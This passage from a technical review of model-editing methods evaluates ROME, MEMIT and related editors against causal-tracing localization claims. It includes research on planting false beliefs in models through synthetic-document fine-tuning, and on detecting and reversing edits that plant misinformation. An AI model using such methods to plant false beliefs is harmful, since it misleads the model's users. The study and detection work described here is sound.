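Suppose an editor uses ROME or MEMIT to change France's capital from Paris to Lyon, with the key at the word "France". The percentages below are averages from the experiments above, so they only suggest what to expect from this edit.

| Prompt and correct answer after the edit | Where the model reads the fact | Does the edit reach it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The capital of France is" (Lyon) | At "France", in the early to middle MLPs | Yes |
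| "The mayor of the capital of France is" (Lyon's mayor) | At "France", followed by a second lookup | Often: 64% for such questions in GPT-J |
| "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is" (Lyon) | At the last token, probably in layers 17 to 21 of GPT-J | Rarely: 3% in GPT-J |
| "Lyon is the capital of" (France) | Probably at "Lyon" | Almost never: 0.9% for reverse questions in Llama 3 8B |
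| "Paris is the capital of" (no longer France) | Probably at "Paris" | Probably not, since the key is different |
| "The relation between Lyon and France is that Lyon is its" (capital) | Unclear | Unknown |

The fifth prompt is easy to overlook. Adding a reverse edit for Lyon does not change the model's association from Paris to France, so the model may name France as the country for both cities.

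### What a trace of every route would need

To cover these routes, an experimenter would have to trace several prompts for each fact, damaging "France" in the direct prompt, "Paris" in the reverse one, and "Eiffel Tower" in the two-step one. Fully tracing GPT-2 XL on prompts of 10, 10 and 14 tokens takes 1,632 restored runs per noise draw, compared with 480 for the first prompt alone.

The two-step prompt also needs a different experiment. Noise on "Eiffel Tower" removes both France and Paris from the computation. If restoring the last token's state brings back "Paris", that state might contain the finished answer or only the bridge entity, France. Applying Meng and colleagues' severing test at the last token could help distinguish these cases. If severing the later MLPs there removes the effect, those MLPs were still needed to produce the answer.

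A route can't be traced if the model never learned it. A model that can't go from Paris to France has no reverse recall to restore, just as it has no recall of the new fact before the edit. The editor would have to assume that the new association belongs where traces of similar facts peak. Two-step prompts also need to be checked for shortcuts, because the trace may otherwise follow the association between the tower and Paris.

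The result would be a list of tokens and layers, and the editor would need a key and a value for each. For the second lookup, the key at the last token can depend on how the question led to France, so a key from the Eiffel Tower prompt might not match one from a prompt about the Louvre. Zhang and colleagues therefore build several two-step prompts for each edit, and Guo, Mao and Guo average over many masked versions of a statement. Neither approach covers every question, and Biran and colleagues expect models to have pathways besides the one they studied.

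## Testing whether the model's knowledge has changed

Paraphrase and neighborhood prompts test an edit with a short prompt and a comparison of a few tokens. An edit can pass and still fail in ordinary use. Suppose an editor has moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Roughly in order of difficulty, these tests go further:

| Test | Example | Failure it can expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free generation | "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", with no limit on the answer | "Rome" comes first, then repetition or nonsense |
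| Mention or negation of the fact | "The Eiffel Tower is not in the city of" | The name alone triggers "Rome" |
| Consequences | "The river closest to the Eiffel Tower is" | The model still answers "Seine" |
| Other facts about the subject | "The Eiffel Tower was built in the year" | The edit has damaged an unrelated attribute |
| Challenge | A debate in which another model argues for Paris | The model drops the new fact |
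| Inner states | A probe that separates true statements from false ones | The model still represents "Paris" as true |
| General ability | School mathematics, code | The edit has damaged other skills |

### Letting the model finish its answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built a dataset called QAEdit from 19,249 ordinary quiz and search questions. They took the questions a model got wrong, edited in the right answers one at a time, and let the model answer again in its own words. Six editors averaged a 38.5 percent success rate on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96 percent under the usual scoring. That average slightly understates how well locate-then-edit methods performed. R-ROME, the more stable version of ROME, reached 58.5 percent and MEMIT 55.2, while GRACE, which keeps its edits in an added module, reached 1.2.

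To find out where the difference comes from, they changed the scoring one step at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8b.

| Scoring | R-ROME | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual method | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Add a task instruction before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Also make the model continue from its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Also have a judge model mark the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% |
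| Also let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The third row removes teacher forcing, in which the test feeds the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with a different first name, a test with teacher forcing still supplies "Horacio" and then gives the model credit for predicting "Coppola".

The usual scoring cuts the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any text after it. One edited model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then kept repeating his name. Since that model does produce the new answer, choosing a better layer to edit probably wouldn't stop the repetition. The optimizer that finds ROME's value vector rewards only the tokens of the answer, not the text that follows.

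An edit can also fail when the question takes a different form. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) took edits that had succeeded with zsRE's questions and turned the questions into sentences for the model to complete. The model failed about 70 percent of the time. For example, GPT-2 XL gave 1904 as Martha Neumark's date of birth when the prompt matched the edit, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. Localization might reduce this failure, since edits to the lookup MLPs carried over to multiple-choice questions much better than edits elsewhere.

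### When the name alone triggers the answer

After an edit that placed the Louvre in Rome, a GPT model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The update formula makes errors like this likely, because the MLP retrieves the new value wherever the edited subject's name appears, and that value can affect the model's output at every later token.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, measured something similar with negation. They made 2,000 edits with each of nine locate-then-edit methods, such as changing Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They then prompted the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also did the reverse, making the edit with the "is not" sentence and testing with the plain one. These are the shares of prompts for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, edited with MEMIT, gave the edit's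 target ("English"):

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits tie the name to the answer and that the words in between hardly matter. They also write that every method fails on every dataset, but in their own results on WikiCounterfact, all nine methods gave the target after "is not" in fewer than 9 percent of cases. The main results lack a baseline for how often an unedited model gives its original answer after "is not", so part of the 69.4 percent could come from a weakness with negation that the model had before the edit.

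A more accurate trace could not fix this. In the example, "not" comes after the name, so no MLP at "Darrieux" can use it, and the edit writes the same value for both sentences. Only later components can distinguish them. The editor could instead add negated sentences to the search for the value and penalize the new answer in those sentences.

The second test turns each edit into a statement and has the model judge it true or false. With MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced the new answer for 93.4 percent of CounterFact edits but judged only 37.3 percent of the statements true, less than the 50 percent expected from guessing. A high score on this test isn't conclusive either, because a damaged model might call most statements true. This may have happened with EMMET on MQuAKE, where the model gave the new answer only 38.2 percent of the time but judged 74.1 percent of the statements true. Including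 statements with the old answer would show whether it did.

Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an input forces a chosen output without changing what the input means. The comparison fits the aim of these editing methods well, which is to find the smallest change that produces the target. It's less clear that the resulting edits are meaningless shortcuts, because an edited value that makes a model write about Loch Lomond near Liberty Island contains information beyond the target word.

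### What follows from a new fact

If Prince gets a new brother, then that brother gets Prince as a sibling, while Prince's mother stays the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the changes that an edit implies its ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with roughly 19 to 27 test questions per edit. They kept only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model knew the necessary facts beforehand. These are ROME's average results on GPT-2 XL for four of their six criteria:

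| Criterion | Example after giving Prince a new sibling | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical generalization | The new sibling's siblings include Prince | 26.5% |
| Composition through the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% |
| Composition through another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 37.6% |

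The models did much better on questions that used another name for the subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson, with accuracy of at least 86.8 percent for every model and method. The fifth and sixth criteria cover these aliases and whether the model still gives a person's existing siblings correctly after an edit adds a new one.

The first three rows agree with the poor results for reverse and two-step questions. The fourth is more surprising because the model had answered these questions correctly before the edit, and no answer should have changed, yet the model got more than 60 percent wrong afterward. The likely cause is essence drift. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts can't detect this damage because they concern other subjects.

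On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 percent on logical generalization for random facts but 5.5 percent for facts about popular subjects, which have more connected facts to update.

Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models. In GPT-2 XL, the model kept its old answer in 27 percent of these failures, gave a non-answer such as "unknown" in 31 percent, and gave a different wrong answer or unrelated text in 42 percent. The old answer was even rarer in LLaMA's failures, at 20.5 percent. Even a trace that found every place from which the model retrieves the old fact would therefore address at most about a quarter of the failures, those in which the old answer returns. Most of the others look like damage or confusion introduced by the edit.

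The models could draw more of these inferences than they did after being edited. When Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, the average score was higher than ROME's by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA.

Sometimes nobody can say what the right consequences of an edit are. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that changes the 1998 basketball MVP from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller. It is unclear whether the edited model should also conclude that Jordan's team missed the finals that year, or that Miller played for it. RippleEdits mostly avoids such questions by using handwritten logical rules and testing only facts within two steps of the edit. When an edit inserts a false fact, there may be no correct answer, and in that case the problem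 is the goal of the edit.

### How deeply a planted belief holds

One way to settle the consequences is to specify them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, wrote a description of several paragraphs for each false fact, including supporting evidence and implications. One of the 24 facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They planted the facts one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using three methods:

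- a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 that another model had written;
- AlphaEdit, with each clause of the description converted into a one-sentence edit;
- fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

The first tests used tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the system prompt or trained on the documents generally used the false temperature, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

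Next they challenged the models, either by telling each one that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the false fact for four rounds. The effects of prompting and AlphaEdit largely disappeared. Models trained on documents usually kept asserting the false fact and even argued for it when debating the second model. They did so less reliably when the falsehood was blatant, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. In Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning had little effect on the facts planted through documents.

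For inner states, they trained a probe on general true and false statements and applied it to the planted facts. After document training, the probe usually classified the planted fact as true and the original as false. It did the same for models with the system prompt. But a system prompt changes no weights, and its effect often vanished in debate, so passing this probe is poor evidence of a lasting change. (The probes used on lookup-stage edits were a different test, because they looked for the old attribute itself.)

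In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained a probe to find any linear direction that separated the false facts from true statements, including on facts left out of the probe's training. The probe detected most of the false facts. The ones it missed had been planted by training on documents and were the most plausible, namely all the events dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact, because the probe partly responded to how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents also used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

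AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because it was built for single triples, and a list of clauses doesn't convey how they fit together. Document training also used far more text per fact. Still, fine-tuning on paraphrases of the description generalized less well than fine-tuning on varied documents, so a large part of the benefit came from seeing the fact in many contexts. Fine-tuning on varied documents worked best, and it includes no step for locating the old fact.

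### Damage that specificity scores miss

In their 2026 paper on edit locality, Liu and colleagues show why the usual specificity scores are uninformative. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 zsRE questions that edits should not affect. Before any edit, the model's answers matched the dataset's on only about 33 percent of them. On the other questions, it still got 37.6 percent of the answer tokens right under teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer. For example, once "Massachusetts" is in the prompt, "Institute of Technology" is an easy guess whatever the question was.

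They then made 2,000 CounterFact edits at once with MEMIT and varied λ, the weight on old behavior, by a factor of 10,000. The usual score stayed between 87.1 and 89.7 percent. A more direct measure, how often the model's top next token is the same before and after editing, ranged from 74.1 to 95.4 percent. On zsRE, the usual score rose from 38.6 percent before editing to 43.3 percent after it, although the top token stayed the same for only 46.0 percent of the questions.

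The new measure also changes the comparison between editors. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit and MEMIT had nearly equal specificity by the usual score, at 87.2 and 87.7 percent. On zsRE, AlphaEdit preserved the top token for 32.6 percent of questions, well below MEMIT's 46.0. So AlphaEdit's approximate null space protected less here than MEMIT's penalty did. (These were single large batches, while AlphaEdit's advantage had appeared in a long series of smaller ones.)

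Comparing top tokens checks only the first token of the answer, and it counts a harmless change, such as starting with "The", as damage. Comparing the five or ten most probable tokens makes the measure less abrupt. A better measure would also help in choosing which layer to edit, because a score this insensitive can't reliably show which layers cause less damage when edited.

### Gradual loss, then collapse

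Most of these failures occur after a single edit or a single batch, but repeated edits cause another. Gupta and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME one fact at a time, using four samples of 1,000 CounterFact records. They regularly tested the model on earlier edits and on four language tasks, including sentiment classification and paraphrase detection.

At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but neighborhood scores fell steadily, the model gradually lost earlier edits, and its performance on the language tasks declined. Then, somewhere between about 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit caused the model to lose almost all the earlier edits and fail the language tasks. New edits soon stopped working too.

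The sudden collapse came from particular edits rather than from damage that built up over many edits. The edit that triggered it also broke an unedited copy of the model, and such edits changed the layer's weights about 400 times as much as normal ones.

Yang and colleagues used R-ROME because the original ROME code used the key inconsistently, an error that no causal trace could have prevented. The likely reason this can be so harmful is that ROME divides by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. This number is always positive when both copies of k\* are the same vector, but it can come close to zero if one copy is an averaged key and the other is not. Dividing by it then produces an enormous update.

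Correcting the key was not enough for long runs of edits. After 1,000 successive QAEdit edits with R-ROME, each of three models answered 0.1 percent of the edited questions correctly in free generation. MEMIT reached at most 0.2 percent. Fine-tuning did best, at 22.9 to 53.1 percent. MEMIT improved when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but no method in the batch experiments reached 30 percent.

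MEMIT's collapse seems to result from the accumulation of many edits. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, GPT-J collapsed after about 1,400 edits made one at a time, but the edit that triggered the collapse did not cause one in an unedited model. The edited layers had drifted steadily from their original weights until, the researchers suggest, the rest of the network could no longer use their output. GPT-2 XL lost its ability to recognize paraphrases well before that point. The choice of which layers to edit may have some influence, since LOKI's choice helped AlphaEdit in long runs of edits.

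Most of the later fixes, including AlphaEdit, change what the update protects. The text used to compute the key statistics matters here too, as Kwon and colleagues found with Qwen3-8B. They also tested OLMo-2, whose training data is public. As edits accumulated, mathematics and coding ability failed before general language ability did. After 2,000 MEMIT edits with Wikipedia statistics, the model scored 35.2 percent on GSM8K's school mathematics and 14.0 percent on a coding test. With statistics from its own pretraining data, it scored 48.5 and 23.8 percent, though the edits were somewhat worse. This part of the loss therefore comes from the protection term, not the trace.

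### Representation shattering

Nishi and colleagues propose that changing one fact damages many others because models arrange related things in shapes, such as a ring for the months of the year, and an edit distorts the whole shape to move one point. They call this distortion representation shattering. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly attributes the unwanted side effects of edits mainly to correlations in the model's latent space.

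To test the idea, they trained a small two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities. The entities form three separate rings, each in a different random order, and the facts say which entity lies one to four places away in either direction. After training, the model's internal vectors formed rings too. With D₀ the table of distances between all pairs of entity vectors before an edit and D\* the same table afterward, the distortion is

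$$R = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_0 \rVert_F}{\lVert D_0 \rVert_F}$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then used ROME to replace correct answers with entities one to four places away. These are the average effects on facts that the editor was trying to preserve:

| Places moved | Loss of accuracy | Distortion R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.9 points | 1.8 |
| 2 | 66.7 points | 20.8 |
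| 3 | 75.5 points | 25.3 |
| 4 | 75.4 points | 27.3 |

Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered accuracy by about 22 points. Across edits, distortion and loss of accuracy were closely related, with an r² of 0.905.

They found the same trend in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about the calendar, for example that August comes eight months after January. As they moved the answers from one to three months away from the truth, the ring of months became more distorted, and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell.

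The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that distortion causes the loss. Moving an answer farther probably also takes a larger weight change, which could cause the distortion and the loss independently. The loss in the toy model also doesn't increase smoothly with distance. On a ring of 2,048 entities, moving an answer two places instead of one adds very little distance, yet the loss jumps from 2 points to 67. A two-layer model also has much less capacity to store facts separately than a large one.

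Nishi and colleagues think that avoiding such damage may require rethinking the approach of localizing a fact and then editing it. If their account is right, a sharper trace of one fact would help little, because it doesn't show which other entities depend on the same weights. For the calendar edits, an editor would need to know how changing January's vector moves the vectors of the other eleven months.

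## Does a successful edit show that the trace was right?

Suppose a trace points to the MLPs around layer 17, an editor rewrites one of them, and the model then gives the new answer. This does not by itself show that the old fact was stored in that MLP, though Meng and colleagues took ROME's success in the traced layers as support for their account of where GPT-2 XL stores facts.

A successful edit shows that the trace was right only if the edit would have failed in a layer that doesn't hold the fact, but Hase and colleagues found that ROME succeeds in almost any layer of GPT-J. Suppose an edit succeeds 99 percent of the time in the layer that holds a fact and 96 percent of the time elsewhere, roughly ROME's scores in GPT-J. Someone who thought a layer had a 50 percent chance of holding the fact should raise that to 50.8 percent after an edit succeeds there.

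### Editing random attention heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) constructed an example where the evidence from editing looks excellent but the localization still fails. They studied truthfulness instead of a single fact, using an earlier method called inference-time intervention. Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads. They took their questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

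1. For every head, they saved its output on truthful and untruthful answers and trained a probe to tell the two apart. The 16 heads with the most accurate probes became the supposed location of truthfulness.
2. At each of these heads, they took the difference between the average output on truthful answers and the average on untruthful ones. They added a multiple of this difference to the head's output while the model wrote its answers.
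3. They repeated the second step at 16 randomly chosen heads, for 16 such random sets.

Judge models rated how truthful and how informative the answers were. The main score was the product of the two ratings, so a model couldn't score well by giving uninformative answers. Editing the 16 picked heads led to far better scores than editing random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

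This comparison favors the picked heads because the probe and the intervention depend on the same activations. If a head's output barely differs between truthful and untruthful answers, its probe is poor, and the direction computed from those activations is mostly noise. The intervention may then fail because of that direction, even though a better one exists at the same head.

Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each location. They paired truthful with untruthful answers and trained the model to prefer the truthful one, changing only the matrix W that carries the heads' outputs into the residual stream. If o is the combined output of all the heads in a layer, the edit changes the residual stream r by

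$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + (a^{T}o)\,W b$$

Training sets the vectors a and b. To confine the edit to certain heads, they forced b to be zero at all the others.

Trained this way, the 16 picked heads did about as well as an edit that could use every head, and far better than the simple intervention had done. But the same random sets that had failed before were now often just as good as the picked heads, so the result is weaker evidence for the localization than it would seem on its own.

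Editing sixteen heads might work just because it can change so many parameters, so the researchers also tried editing single heads. Of 24 heads chosen at random, 5 worked as well as tuning the whole model, and none of the 5 had an accurate probe. If the sample was representative, about 210 of the 1,024 heads would work as well, though with only 24 sampled, the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 430. Location still made some difference, since the other 19 heads worked less well.

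The single-head edits are also less local than they appear. As Wang and Veitch describe the method, only b is confined to the chosen head. The vector a, which sets the strength of the edit, can use the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit at an unimportant head could therefore depend on information about truthfulness from another head. This weakens the experiment as evidence that truthfulness has no particular location, but it doesn't make a successful edit better evidence of a location.

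The picked heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter for what the model "knows" and not for what it writes, though they caution that this isn't rigorous evidence either. The experiment covers one model, one behavior and heads chosen by probes, so it doesn't directly test causal traces of facts. But a test of those traces also needs a control at random sites, with an edit that suits those sites equally well.

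### An edit through a direction the model doesn't use

Why would an edit work where the fact isn't? Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an answer in simple algebra. Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The input affects the output through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero.

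We now patch a single direction by copying the hidden vector's component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from one run into another. If the run we change has x = 1 and the other has x = 5, their hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their components along v differ by 4/√2, and adding 4/√2 times v to the first vector gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5.

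The patch works perfectly, although v leaves out the only unit that carries the signal. The first unit differs between the two runs, and the second turns this difference into a change in the output. Patching either unit alone would not change the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Anyone who concludes that such a patch has found where the model represents x has fallen for what they call an interpretability illusion.

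An MLP has many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 XL, the output matrix turns 6,400 activations into 1,600 numbers, so at least 4,800 dimensions of the activations, called the matrix's null space, have no effect on anything later. The activations can still differ along these dimensions between prompts about the Eiffel Tower and prompts about the Colosseum.

Makelov and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 small on a task that involves completing a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer. Each score is the share of the model's preference for the right name that the patch removed, and a score above 100 percent means that the patch reversed the preference on average.

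| What they patched | In the layer 8 MLP | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part of the direction removes most of the patch's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly favors the right name. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Illusory directions also appear when the MLP's weights are replaced with random matrices. Random weights contain nothing learned from data, so a successful patch there can't show that the MLP represents anything.

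### The link to ROME

A ROME edit changes the output matrix from W to W + abᵀ, which adds (bᵀx)a to the MLP's output for activations x. Removing a direction v from the activations also changes the output:

$$\text{edit: } (b^{T}x)\,a \qquad\qquad \text{intervention: } -(v^{T}x)\,Wv$$

The two match if Wv points along a and vᵀx behaves like −bᵀx, up to a scaling factor. Makelov and colleagues look for a v of the form

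$$v = \alpha W^{+}a + u, \qquad Wu = 0$$

where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, so that WW⁺a = a. The first part of v writes the new content into the residual stream. The second part, u, lies in the null space and can't affect the output by itself, so the researchers are free to choose it so that v responds to the edited subject.

In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this intervention raised the new answer's probability and disturbed the model overall about as much as the ROME edit did. Without u, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. So a rank-one edit can succeed as long as the activations identify the subject and W can write in the required direction, even if the old fact isn't in that layer. This explains how ROME can work far from a trace's peak.

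The explanation fits some layers better than others, and the close match begins just above layer 18, the layer ROME normally edits in this model. Makelov and colleagues also judged the edits only by the rewrite score and the total disturbance, and they say that tests on related facts would be better. They don't consider it a flaw for an edit to use a dormant route, because an edit is supposed to change the model. But it is a mistake to treat the edit's success as evidence of where the fact was stored.

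### Replies to the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these directions are part of how networks represent things, and that a good method should find them.

One of their objections is to the test that removes the disconnected part. They apply it to the third hidden unit in the small network, which actually carries the signal. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder produces a fifth of the full effect (an output of 1.8 instead of 5), so the true direction would count as an illusion under this test.

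That result depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and once the remainder is scaled up to that length, the output is 5 again. But the illusory direction then passes the test too, because the toy network's single output depends on only one direction, so every remainder becomes the same vector once scaled. The toy network shows how an illusory patch works, but it is too small to show whether the test can detect one.

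Wu and colleagues also object that, in the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts. This is a good reason not to interpret these directions as features of the model. But it doesn't mean that a successful edit shows the trace was right, because ROME also fits its value to one fact at a time.

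The dispute is partly about what counts as the true explanation. Makelov and colleagues concede that an MLP could contain two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely, because it would have to happen in nearly every MLP between two parts of the model that communicate.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) treat this as a question about measurement. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, they note that trained directions often change the output more than copying the whole state does. They prove that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained by DAS to judge movie reviews moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole final state did.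 If copying the whole state moves the answer by 1 and the direction moves it by 3, the rest of the state must move it by about −2.

The excess came mostly from the training objective. DAS usually trains a direction to produce the largest possible effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of the whole state instead, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend reporting the whole state's effect next to that of every trained direction. By that standard, the MLP direction in GPT-2 small is suspicious, because its effect is 46.7 percent and the whole state's is −8 percent. The effect of the residual stream direction is only modestly larger than that of its whole state.

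Their theory doesn't cover weight edits, but ROME also searches for a value that makes the new answer more probable. A very high probability after the edit may therefore reflect the strength of the optimization, and doesn't necessarily mean that the layer was a natural place for the fact.

### Repeating the edit at random sites

Testing the edit at random sites is informative only if the comparison is fair. The edit should change the same kind and number of components at each site, with the learning rate or strength tuned separately for each. A traced site would beat 19 random ones by chance 1 time in 20. If 5 out of 24 random sites match the traced one, as happened with single heads in Alpaca-7B, we learn little about the site from the edit's success.

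The test should also be one that an edit can fail, such as the multiple-choice questions and retraining that Guo and colleagues used.

Switching components off is a better check than inserting a new answer, because it adds nothing that could outweigh the old fact. If the model loses the old answer but still gets similar facts right, it was using those components for that fact. The result is less informative if the old answer remains, because later layers can compensate for the missing components.

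### Looking for facts in known weights

The most direct check is to put information into known weights and see whether a localization method finds them. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) did this with the INJ benchmark in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after their models' training data ended. For each sentence, they randomly picked 0.1 or 1 percent of the MLP value vectors across all layers and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. They then tested whether each localization method could identify the neurons that belong to these vectors.

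They tested five methods:

- Activations picks neurons by how strongly they respond.
- IG is the integrated-gradients score from the work on knowledge neurons.
- Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time.
- Slimming and Hard Concrete, both adapted from methods for shrinking networks, learn which neurons to keep so that the model can still produce the sentence with as few as possible.

All five methods did far better than chance. In one test, the sentence occupied 0.1 percent of the neurons, and each method could select 0.5 percent of the neurons in each layer. Hard Concrete found more than 80 percent of the right neurons in three of four models, while a random choice would find about 0.5 percent. But because it could select five times as many neurons as the sentence occupied, only about 16 of every 100 selected neurons were correct at 80 percent recall.

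Their DEL benchmark uses text that a model had memorized in ordinary training, such as addresses and passages from poems. Nobody knows where that text is, so they switched off the named neurons and measured how many of its tokens the model still predicted correctly. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after switching off 0.5 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Target text | Other memorized texts |
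| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 |
| Slimming | −57.8 | −6.4 |
| Zero-Out | −46.1 | −4.8 |
| IG | −40.8 | −3.4 |
| Activations | −29.5 | −4.7 |
| Random neurons | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The last row makes this good evidence. Removing random neurons had little effect, while every method found neurons whose removal affected the target much more than other texts. In contrast, a trained edit of Alpaca-7B often worked as well at random heads as at the picked ones. The two experiments differ in other ways besides the kind of test, but one would expect this contrast if the effect of removal depends on what is already at a site and the effect of editing mostly doesn't.

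The two benchmarks rank the methods in much the same order, so success with planted sentences seems to predict success with naturally learned ones. But none of the methods isolated a single text. Switching off the neurons for one mailing address also damaged the model's memory of others. This could be a failure of the method, or the model may use the same neurons for several related texts.

Removing neurons across 47 layers erased the target much better than removing the same number from one layer. Layer 1 was the exception, but removals there damaged all the memorized texts. This suggests that memorized text is spread over many layers, so any method that picks a single layer would suit it poorly.

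Neither benchmark shows whether causal tracing works, because Chang and colleagues didn't test it. They also distinguish memorizing a passage word for word from knowing a fact that can be worded in many ways. The planted sentences occupy random neurons in every layer, so a trace that ranks layers could not find them. A fairer test would plant each fact in the MLP of one layer, trace it, and check whether the trace peaks at that layer.

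### Finding where somebody edited

Every edited model contains a fact in known weights, and Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* that those weights can reveal the edit. They worry that someone might distribute a model with misinformation planted in it. They assume access only to the edited weights, not to the original matrix or the editing prompt.

ROME adds a multiple of one vector to each row of a matrix. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80 percent of these additions point the same way, so the rows become more alike. The average similarity between rows rose more than 175-fold for one relation in GPT-2 XL and more than 25-fold for another in GPT-J, which makes the edited layer easy to spot. In Llama 3, the additions are split about evenly between the two directions, and the similarity didn't rise noticeably.

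They could also recover the new answer. They fed the model five meaningless tokens, inserted an edited matrix, and trained the other weights in that layer so that the model would output the edit's object, using 600 edited matrices as examples. On edits not used in training, the model output the right object 99.4 percent of the time for GPT-2 XL, 96.5 percent for Llama 3 and 91.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. For AlphaEdit, accuracy was below 3 percent in both models tested, probably because its edits are less prominent in the weights.

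To undo an edit, they used singular value decomposition to break the edited matrix into rank-one pieces, then removed the largest ones. Removing 11 pieces restored GPT-2 XL's original next token for 94.5 percent of edits, and removing 15 restored Llama 3's for 80 percent. The best result for Qwen2.5-7B was 62.9 percent. Edits made with AlphaEdit were again harder to undo, and reversing 81 percent of them in GPT-2 XL required removing 475 pieces from each edited matrix.

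Removing what ROME added brings back roughly the original matrix, and with it the original behavior, whether or not that matrix ever held the fact. The return of the old answer therefore doesn't show that the old fact was still in the edited matrix. The method locates the edit because a single large update leaves an unusual mark. Ordinary training builds up a fact through many small updates mixed with those for everything else, so there is no reason to expect a similar mark from the original fact.

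### Choosing the location before training

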